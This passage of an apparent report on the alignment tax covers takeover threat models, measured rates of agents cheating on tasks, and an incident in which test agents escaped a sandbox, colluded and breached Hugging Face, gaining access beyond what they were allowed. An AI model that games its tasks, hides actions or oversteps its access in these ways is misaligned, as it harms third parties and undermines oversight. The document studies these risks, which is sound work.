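Progress on alignment may make people complacent. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A method may also work well on current systems and then fail on more capable ones, after people have stopped worrying. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft failed to fix its erratic Bing chatbot before release, because this alerted many people to the problem and did little harm. They recommend outside audits of high-risk systems and expert scrutiny of companies' safety claims. Researchers should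 make clear when a method may not work on stronger systems, and developers should keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after releasing it.

The second problem is what they call a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a company would gain 10 billion dollars from a release and lose 20 billion in a catastrophe, while society would gain 50 billion and lose 10 trillion. The company will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 50 percent, but the release benefits society only if the chance is below 0.5 percent. At 60 percent, the company holds the system back out of self-interest, which also protects everyone else. If alignment research lowers the chance to 10 percent, the company releases the system, and society's expected loss from a catastrophe is a trillion dollars.

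The valley is a problem for developers that judge the risk fairly well. A careless developer that sees no danger would have released the system at 60 percent anyway, so the same research is an improvement in its case. Guest and colleagues propose licences that would let regulators block a release, and a "Windfall Clause" under which developers redistribute profits above some very high level. They also propose limiting how many developers can decide alone to release a system, by restricting access to large computing clusters and protecting the most dangerous models from theft.

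The third problem is the "bad principal", an owner, such as the would-be ruler, who wants to misuse an obedient system. Better alignment makes this problem worse, so it needs other remedies. Guest and colleagues propose denying malicious groups large amounts of computing power, restricting the release of the most powerful models' parameters, deterring misuse with criminal penalties, and repairing weaknesses in computer systems before anyone exploits them.

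They are confident that such measures can keep alignment work very beneficial overall. But a government would have to impose many of these measures, because a company in the dangerous valley profits from being there.

### Paying only where it matters

A developer that balks at a large tax might still pay it on a small part of its work. A proposal from 2026 would reserve very expensive, very reliable AI agents for the few tasks in which a mistake could be catastrophic, such as developing the next generation of AI. The extra money could pay for constant monitoring, or for models that researchers have examined far more thoroughly. If a reliable agent costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one and handles 0.1 percent of the tasks, the total cost is

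$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.099$$

times what it was, a rise of about 10 percent. This could bring methods that seemed hopelessly expensive within reach of a developer under competitive pressure. The saving depends on keeping the dangerous share small, since at 1 percent of tasks the total cost nearly doubles. Companies already do something like this with money, by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send them requests.

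It is harder to know in advance which tasks are dangerous. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test in July escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer could easily have classed an offline test as harmless. An unaligned system might also choose a routine task for its attack because that task has fewer safeguards. The cheap agents would therefore need strict limits on what they can reach. A developer that will not pay for safety would refuse even the 10 percent.

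### What alignment costs now

Recent measurements of the tax mostly concern lost performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) compares a model's scores before and after safety training, much as *SAVeR$^2$* does, but it uses general tests and allows a negative tax when safety training improves the model. The paper tries to reduce the tax by constraining safety training so that, to a first approximation, it does not change general ability.

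Companies seldom release an unaligned version of a finished model, so *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the safety tax across languages, uses versions of four open-weight models with the refusals removed. The procedure removes a single direction from the model's internal calculations and leaves most of its abilities intact. If it does some damage, the modified model performs worse than a true unaligned version would, and the comparison understates the tax. Like *SAVeR$^2$*, the paper covers only how models handle harmful requests.

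None of these scores accounts for delay. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, because of what the training was teaching its models. Nobody has published an estimate of how much Anthropic lost by pausing, but the pause shows that a leading developer accepted a real setback while racing its competitors.

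### How unevenly developers buy safety

Outsiders rarely learn what a company spends on alignment, but they can test how its systems behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. In one of them, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The tracker and Faisal give these results, among others:

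| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, a spread nearly as wide as the industry's. Whether Google would be classed as a developer that pays for safety therefore depends on the model. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. That could mean that the company spent more on alignment, that alignment became cheaper, or that customers dislike agents that cheat.

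The estimates are too rough to rank the best models with certainty. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

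How often a model cheats is a reasonable proxy for how aligned it is, because an agent that fakes a result is not trying to do what its operator wants. But the measured rate depends heavily on the test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that small changes in wording altered models' behaviour so much that such tests are noisy and easy to game. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a set of programming tasks on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds, since its automated monitor may miss cases.

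How often a model cheats also depends on the agents it works with. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A model that rarely cheats alone could therefore behave much worse in a team, especially if the team includes another developer's model that cheats more often.

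At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI said, "We're only as safe as the least safe model." By that standard, the 62.8 percent matters more than the 0.8. But harm also depends on what a model can do, and a weak model that often cheats may be less dangerous than a much stronger one that rarely does. The open-weight models pose a more lasting problem, because their developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

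## Whether a majority with aligned AI can hold off a minority without it

Cheap alignment would be enough if the developers that adopt it could protect everyone from those that don't. In a written exchange in 2022, Christiano said he wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI could, so that people could expect to hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He also wanted it to help with alignment research and with agreements between AI companies. Aligned AI would only have to keep up with unaligned AI, so Christiano treats a low alignment tax as the right technical goal.

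Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that matching the capabilities of unaligned AI would not be enough. He thought that even if developers could align systems as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, they would die unless they immediately used those systems to stop everyone else. Equal capability would not protect the aligned side if attacking is easier than defending.

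Christiano doesn't accept that the world would need such luck. He argues that the same reasoning would make it mere luck that terrorists haven't found a way to kill everyone. He agrees that killing everyone will get easier, but he expects this to happen gradually and the world to respond along the way. He expects people to develop defenses against particular weapons, especially engineered diseases, and states to use laws and treaties to keep particular destructive technologies away from most people. Some technologies will be too easy to make for a narrow agreement to work, and for those he expects stronger general agreements and perhaps, eventually, a strong world government.

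He doesn't think this defence can last indefinitely without those agreements. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) had already conceded that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, though he still considered the work very valuable.

A delay is useful only if people can do something with it. Christiano argues that even two years, say from 2045 to 2047, could make a difference to a world that was unprepared at the start, because machines would by then do most of the thinking. He prefers to measure time by how much thinking and acting gets done, which he calls subjective time. By that measure, the two years might contain decades or centuries of work on treaties and defences. But this helps only if the machines doing the work represent human interests fairly well. Some of the work also can't speed up with the thinking, since people still have to ratify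 a treaty and builders still have to put up a vaccine factory.

### What a low tax does for the defenders

Christiano's optimism depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that the second player has no winning strategy in certain two-player games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

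Christiano applies a looser version to AI. If unaligned systems have a good way of gaining influence, people with aligned systems can copy it. Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. If the people split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and following the same strategy, they should expect to end up with about 99 percent of whatever there is to gain. They could do better by working together. One commenter on the assumption concluded that careless and malicious developers would be "basically fine as long as they don't start out with too many resources".

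The copy has to be nearly as good as the original, and the alignment tax is one reason it might not be. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let the careful developers start with $M$ times the non-payer's resources, and let both sides reinvest everything. The tax slows the careful side, so that each doubling takes it $1+\tau$ times as long as it takes the non-payer. The non-payer catches up after

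$$n = \frac{1+\tau}{\tau}\,\log_2 M$$

of its own doublings.

| Extra time the careful side needs per doubling ($\tau$) | Doublings to catch up from 1% of resources | Doublings to catch up from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 670 | 320 |
| 10% | 73 | 35 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 100% | 13 | 6 |

Seventy-three doublings would multiply the non-payer's resources by about $10^{22}$, which is more than the Earth could supply. Thirteen would multiply them by about 10,000, which an economy run by machines might manage. A tax that doubles the time is therefore dangerous to the defenders, but if the non-payer starts with 1 percent, the difference between a 10 percent tax and a 1 percent tax hardly matters. Research that lowers the tax can still help everyone else stay ahead of a developer whose maximum tax is zero, even though it could never persuade that developer to pay.

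The calculation leaves out fighting and assumes that both sides want only influence they can use for any purpose. Most of the exceptions Christiano lists arise because people also want other things. They need food and breathable air, so an unaligned system could gain by threatening to release a plague, and people have no equivalent threat. An unaligned system may also gamble with everyone's survival when its chances look good enough. People want to live well in the meantime, which uses resources that a machine would reinvest. An attacker might also talk people out of what they want.

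A critic of the assumption added that an obedient system may have to keep checking what its owner wants, which a system without an owner doesn't have to do. Christiano answered that owners can give an AI broad orders, such as to gain influence and then leave the owner in control of that influence, without having to approve every move.

The law also stops defenders from copying an attacker's methods. An unaligned system can break into data centres to spread itself, and hire people with money from hacked bank accounts. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that the owners of an aligned system would be liable if it did the same. A private company's defensive AI could protect its clients' servers but do little elsewhere. A police AI could act only after someone had broken the law, and only on its own territory, and a military AI acting abroad might start a war. Careless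 developers pose a particular problem, because they may not consent to anyone shutting their systems down. Obeying the law also brings some benefits, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities.

### Using up the easy gains

Christiano (2022) writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that aligned systems can also consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as a gap in the market or an engineering problem that a slightly better system could solve. A highly capable AI would find far fewer of them in an economy where slightly weaker systems had been at work for a year than in today's economy.

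This is why Christiano doubts Yudkowsky's stories in which one system suddenly invents nanotechnology and overpowers everyone. Before any AI could do that, he argues, other AIs would already have transformed research, or else killed people in "more boring ways". He still thinks humanity would almost certainly lose control of its future to an incredibly powerful unaligned system running on a server farm.

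The argument has at least two gaps. According to *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, aligned systems fill only the legal niches, which leaves theft, a profitable business, open to others. An attacker may also need very little of the economy, since a system looking for a single weapon doesn't have to outcompete a car manufacturer.

### What a rogue system takes with it

Another difficulty is that an AI company's resources are unusually easy to take. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine a company called Alpha that spends a trillion dollars on an AGI called Alice. Alice copies itself to the internet, incurs no alignment tax and tries to outcompete Alpha. At first, Alice seems to have no chance, since Alpha has between 100 and a million times the resources and only a very large tax would let Alice catch up.

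They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with 100 million dollars, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take about 13 years. One reader noted that it would take far longer with ordinary returns. At 10 percent a year against the fund's 5 percent, it would take nearly two centuries. But an employee who leaves knowing the fund's trading strategies has taken something worth perhaps 10 percent of the fund, because other funds would pay for them.

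Alice is in the same position, since it consists of the parameters that Alpha paid to train. It could offer them to a rival, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on models like Alice would be worth one to three times the training cost, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would win 10 to 50 percent of the market. On those assumptions, the parameters are worth between 50 and 750 billion dollars to Beta. (Xu and Shulman put the upper end at 1.5 trillion, but that seems to assume Beta wins the whole market.) Another reader thought a second seller would often cut profits by much more than half, and Xu agreed that in theory the price of software should fall almost to nothing.

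Even a small fraction of a trillion dollars would give a rogue system far more influence than one would expect from the amount. A developer that doesn't pay for safety need not be malicious to help such a system, only careless enough to buy a stolen AI when the AI itself is the seller. The majority's lead therefore depends partly on security, because a developer that obtains an advanced model this way benefits from other developers' spending.

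Donald Hobson, another reader, rejected the idea of comparing resources because an attacker can steal them, sabotage them, or use them for its own ends while they nominally stay with their owner. In his example, an AI doesn't need its own nuclear weapons if it can use a carefully written message to persuade the military to aim theirs where the AI wants.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed with Hobson. He cited the conquistadors Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who each conquered far larger populations with a handful of men. One such conquest might be luck, but three by men from the same small region within a generation suggest that a few people with the right advantages can beat a great many. But Cortés also had thousands of local allies, so his victory owed much to divisions among the people he conquered. Perhaps more troubling, Kokotajlo also pointed out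 that Alpha still runs its own copy of Alice, which might refuse to help or quietly undermine Alpha's plans. If so, much of the majority's apparent strength belongs to the other side.

### Power compared with everyone else's

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) defends the majority's chances more directly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was then also working at OpenAI, argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the harm it can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Such a country might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because others are so much stronger.

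Barak treats intelligence, roughly, as something produced by computing power and divided among attackers, defenders and ordinary business. The world is fairly orderly today because it spends much more on police, armies and other defenses than criminals and rogue states spend on attack. AI multiplies what both sides can do, so order should survive as long as defenders keep a large enough lead. He accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but thinks the difference must be finite. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to rise faster than its size. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is harder than killing them in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extraordinarily hard.

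North Korea is only partial evidence that a majority can hold off a minority. Other countries have kept it from conquering anyone, but they haven't taken away its nuclear weapons. Its leaders presumably hold back because they want to survive, and that kind of deterrence would not work on a cult that wanted to end the world.

The outcome also depends on how much of its computing power the majority devotes to defence. If a non-payer has 1 percent of the world's computing power and uses all of it to attack, while everyone else devotes 5 percent of theirs to defence, the defenders' advantage is only about 5 to 1, although they own 99 times as much. For an advantage of 100 to 1 with the same 5 percent devoted to defence, the non-payer's share would have to be below about one part in 2,000. Barak wants developers to always commit a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their computing power to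 safety, and this calculation shows why that might be expensive.

How large a majority defenders would need is uncertain. In the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak suggested that 5,000 biologists trying to foresee and prevent attacks would have a good chance against 50 trying to cause as much harm as possible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that attackers' advantage in biology could be well over 100 to 1 for some period, in which case 5,000 might not be enough. Barak answered that he wasn't an expert in biology, and that intelligence might not be what limits either side.

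Barak also rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He expects the aligned superintelligences, if they dominate, to discover each dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. He trusts governments more than Bostrom does because they mobilised quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and imposed very harsh restrictions. The pandemic instead lowered Christiano's estimate of the chance that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, which he had put at even odds in 2019. A commenter on Barak's essay added that the world spent much more on fighting COVID than it would cost to create such a pandemic.

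### Three things that decide whether defence can work

Barak and Bensinger disagree partly about what kind of conflict to expect. Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes kinds of conflict by three properties of a weapon or method of attack.

One factor is the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop the attack. If tiny defensive machines could reliably destroy tiny hostile ones before they did any harm, building defences would make at least as much sense as attacking first. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of offence having the advantage. No country can do much to stop a large launch, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation.

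Tyre also asks how far intelligence can make up for a lack of material resources. Suppose two AIs fight each other with drones, and one is 50% more intelligent than the other. If the less intelligent one needs only a few more drones to compete, a majority with most of the world's factories should be safe. If it needs a thousand times as many, a small lead in intelligence could outweigh nearly everything the majority owns.

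The third property is whether an attacker can prepare cheaply or quietly. Nuclear weapons greatly favour the attacker, but making them requires scarce uranium and a large, visible industry, which is why so few states have them. If an attacker can build a weapon in an ordinary laboratory for a few hundred dollars, nobody is likely to notice in time.

According to Tyre, defence fails if even one available method of attack is cheap or quiet and also favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. Tyre adds that the leading system must not be far more capable than the runner-up, and that the defenders' AIs must not collude with the attacker.

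Passing all these tests might still not be enough. A system that was cleverer than its opponents but could not win a fight might spend months or years trading shares and selling better products until it was also richer than they were. Aligned competitors would be less useful against a secret weapon, but here they would be trading the same shares and selling similar products, so Christiano's argument about free energy is most persuasive in this case.

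### The weakest front

Tyre concludes that the conditions for defence probably won't hold, mainly because the attacker chooses where to fight. Defenders may be ahead in computer security, the air and most of medicine, but an attacker that knows this will attack wherever they are weakest. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* states the same idea as a "single domain theorem": if offence wins in any one area sufficient for a takeover, the whole defence fails.

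Suppose there are ten such areas, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each. If the chances are independent, they hold all ten only 60 percent of the time. Better defences in nine of the areas won't help much if the attacker can find the tenth. Within a single area, however, several imperfect defences can work very well together if the same attack has to get past all of them. If three independent barriers each stop 90 percent of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

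New technology also keeps changing what the majority must defend against. Tyre points out that even if defence is ahead when AIs first become good at science, the next generation of systems could make new weapons possible within months, and defenders would have to be lucky again. A commenter on Barak's essay argued similarly that each dangerous technology is a separate risk, and that a defence can be possible in principle but out of reach at the time. For example, people in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid, although a later civilisation might. The world has survived nuclear weapons so far, with some very close calls, but the commenter doubted that it would survive several more such technologies if they all arrived within a few years.

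A reader of Tyre's argument objected that real wars don't work this way. By Tyre's reasoning, Russia should have beaten Ukraine easily because it could choose among many ways of attacking, but it didn't. New weapons have often given attackers a large advantage in one part of a war without deciding the outcome. German submarines did terrible damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Convoys eventually reduced the damage, much as armoured ships had once reduced the advantage of heavy guns.

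Tyre wasn't sure how to answer this. One possibility is that most aggressors want to take what their enemies have, which rules out methods that would destroy it. Russia could devastate Ukraine with nuclear weapons if destruction were all it wanted. Another possibility is that the historical record is biased, because people remember the wars in which neither side had an overwhelming advantage, while the others ended quickly or never began.

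The first answer suggests that the objection applies more strongly to some non-payers than to others. A would-be ruler has to win and then hold something worth ruling, so success on one front may not be enough, and the majority can recover elsewhere. A cult that wants to kill everyone needs to succeed on only one front. An unaligned system might resemble either, depending on whether it still needs people and their factories.

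### When takeoff is fast

All the arguments for the majority assume that most of the resources today will still be most of the resources when the fight begins. A fast takeoff could change that within weeks. Suppose a non-payer starts with 1 percent of the world's effective computing power, meaning the power of its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its software. It then starts to improve itself three months before anyone else can, while the others stand still. Its share at the end of the three months depends on how quickly its power doubles:

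| Time to double | Growth in three months | Share after three months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times | 1.2% |
| One month | 8 times | 7% |
| Two weeks | about 90 times | 48% |
| One week | about 8,000 times | 99% |

A three-month lead gives almost no advantage if the doubling time is a year, but if it is a week, the same lead gives a developer that skips safety work the dominant position the majority started with, however small the alignment tax was. The outcome then depends on who starts first, so the majority's wealth helps only if it lets a careful developer start first.

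A majority with aligned AI can probably hold off a minority without it, but this is not certain. A large company has more chips and researchers than a cult, but in the discussion of Barak's essay one commenter argued that misaligned AI is easier to build, so the most powerful systems at any time will tend to be misaligned. Barak replied that alignment makes AI more useful, which gives companies a reason to spend more on it. The commenter objected that a system that only pretends to be aligned would seem just as useful until it was too late. If developers mistake such a system for an aligned one, the majority may lose its lead without knowing it.

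Chips and factories can't double every week, so the bottom rows of the table require enormous gains from software alone. Another commenter thought there was about a 55 percent chance that such runaway improvement is feasible, but added that it need not be arbitrarily fast. The commenter thought that even if AI went from the level of a brilliant scientist to superintelligence in six months, that could be long enough to win a war. Christiano expects AI to improve itself gradually, by doing research much as people do, and sees no threshold at which progress suddenly takes off. But he sees a real chance that takeoff lasts only months.

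Defenders need some of those months for work that takes more than intelligence. They have to detect an attack, agree on what is happening, and then make equipment and get it to people. Even a majority that owns nearly all the world's factories can't use them to protect anyone if the attack is over before the first delivery.

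## What cyberattacks and biology show about attack and defence

So far, this report has used an invented number for *d*, the chance that a dangerous deployment ends in catastrophe. Nobody can measure *d* directly, but a system from a developer that doesn't pay for safety might well do its harm through computer networks or disease. People already use AI to attack and defend in both fields, so both offer some evidence about which side AI helps more.

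### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the offence-defence balance can change as attackers and defenders both invest more, although many writers treat it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for each dollar of defence. For example, a country that can only afford a wall along half its border gains little, because an invader can go round it. With twice the money, the country can close the whole border, which makes the invader's task much more than twice as hard.

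Their software example concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found in a program and its defenders haven't. The program has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If the attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender *D*, the attacker can expect to end up with

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

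zero-days. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the formula gives:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
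| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Past the midpoint, the attacker keeps finding flaws that the defender already knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defender eventually has enough troops to fill the front. They think the pattern might also hold for drone swarms, but probably not for missile defence.

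AI that makes flaws easier to find has a similar effect to attackers and defenders both putting in more effort. In the model, better tools could therefore make software more dangerous for a while and then safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous, partly because different automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

The model's conclusion that the defence eventually wins depends on some generous assumptions. Programmers keep writing new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers create them. The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice somebody has to write a fix and everybody else has to install it. In a large program, finding nearly all the flaws may not be enough. If there are 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 99 percent of them, an attacker that finds everything can still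 use the other ten.

### Giving defenders a head start

In the model, both sides search at the same time. An AI company can instead let defenders use a new AI model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and worked with organisations including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla reported that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla concluded that the supply of flaws is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

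UK AISI tried something similar on its own cloud systems, where its staff used frontier models to find and fix several real faults in two weeks. Far more faults have been fixed across the whole industry, though nobody has worked out how many of those fixes are due to early access. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month and that major companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

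It is hard to tell from such counts how close the defenders are to the end of the table, because nobody knows *N*. A thousand flaws could be most of those in the kernel or a small part of them. If a stronger model searched the same code and found little, that would be better evidence that the defenders are close. In Firefox the stronger model found about twelve times as many flaws as the weaker one, which suggests that the weaker model had missed most of them, and the stronger one may have missed most of them too.

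How long defenders' head start lasts depends on how quickly attackers get comparable models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of today's best systems during 2027, because they trail the frontier by four to six months. A developer that won't pay for safety and relies on downloaded models would then be searching software whose flaws defenders had already found and patched, provided users had installed the patches. The NCSC now wants patches installed within hours on systems exposed to the internet.

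### The autumn of 2026

In the short run, the NCSC expected attackers to gain more from AI than defenders. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, argued in September that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or doesn't, while a defender's AI has no such signal. The defender's AI also has to act on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the kind of outage the defender fears, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by then software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but attacks had not risen comparably.

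Two months later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined hacking software originally written to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be built more for stealth.

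Something similar happened in other countries. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day). AI probably played a part in many of the October breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

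These reports describe many more attacks, but very few that a careful organisation could not have stopped. That is fairly good news for the majority's chances, though it depends on organisations being careful. A fix that a manufacturer released this morning does not protect a hospital server that nobody has updated since last year.

Even well-maintained networks may not stay safe for long. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many good practices and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed even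 the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The institute ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Non-payers would switch them off too, so the result is a better guide to what they could do than to what ordinary customers can do, for which it is a poor guide. The simulated network also had no security team, which is a more serious limitation. If such attacks are easy to notice, a real company might have interrupted one during those 15 hours. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The NCSC therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though it thought the latest models could perhaps get into some proportion of British company networks.

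### The break-in at Hugging Face

Chismon and the NCSC were mostly concerned with criminals and hostile states, but the attack on Hugging Face in July came from a test at OpenAI, a large developer with its own safety staff. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

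Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers it required, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had got them, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

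OpenAI does pay for alignment, and it delayed its next model after the incident. But it had missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in May, and when a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in forbidden ways.

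The damage was serious but limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the platform's public models, which a great many people download and run. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

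Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. So for several days Hugging Face knew more about the attack than OpenAI, whose agents had caused it.

Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A model that refuses to help a victim falls short of Christiano's aim that aligned AI should keep up with unaligned AI. Ordinary measurements of the alignment tax miss this drawback of safeguards.

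The incident is weak evidence for a low *d*, because agents got out of control at a leading developer and no catastrophe followed. But these agents were trying to get a better test score, not to kill anyone or hold on to power, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). METR's inquiry didn't cover the extent of the damage, so the damage figures come from the two companies, and state attorneys general are still investigating.

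The incident is more informative about *q*, the yearly chance that a developer deploys a dangerous system, which the earlier example put at 1 percent for developers that pay for alignment. In the summer of 2026 alone, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as using exposed passwords. If incidents this small count as dangerous deployments, 1 percent is much too low.

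### Why biology is slower to defend

A software company can send a fix to a billion computers overnight, but vaccines take much longer to reach people. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was fast by historical standards. By then the world had recorded about 1.5 million deaths, and most people still had to wait months for a dose. AI may cut vaccine design to days, but factories still have to make the vaccine, trials take time and people have to agree to the injection.

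Delay is so harmful because infections multiply. If cases double every week, responding ten weeks late means dealing with about a thousand times as many. A company can also shut down an infected server and restore it from a backup, but doctors can't do that with a patient.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's hope for the defence depends on attackers having a limited number of openings, which a defender can eventually cover. In biology, defenders can't realistically stockpile a vaccine against every pathogen someone might make. Air filters and good masks work better because they block a route of infection whatever the germ. But they protect only the buildings and people that have them when an outbreak starts, so somebody has to pay for them years in advance, against a danger that may never come.

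Attackers face physical obstacles too, and Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though it had trained scientists. How much *d* rises in biology therefore depends on how many of those obstacles AI removes.

### How much AI helps with biology

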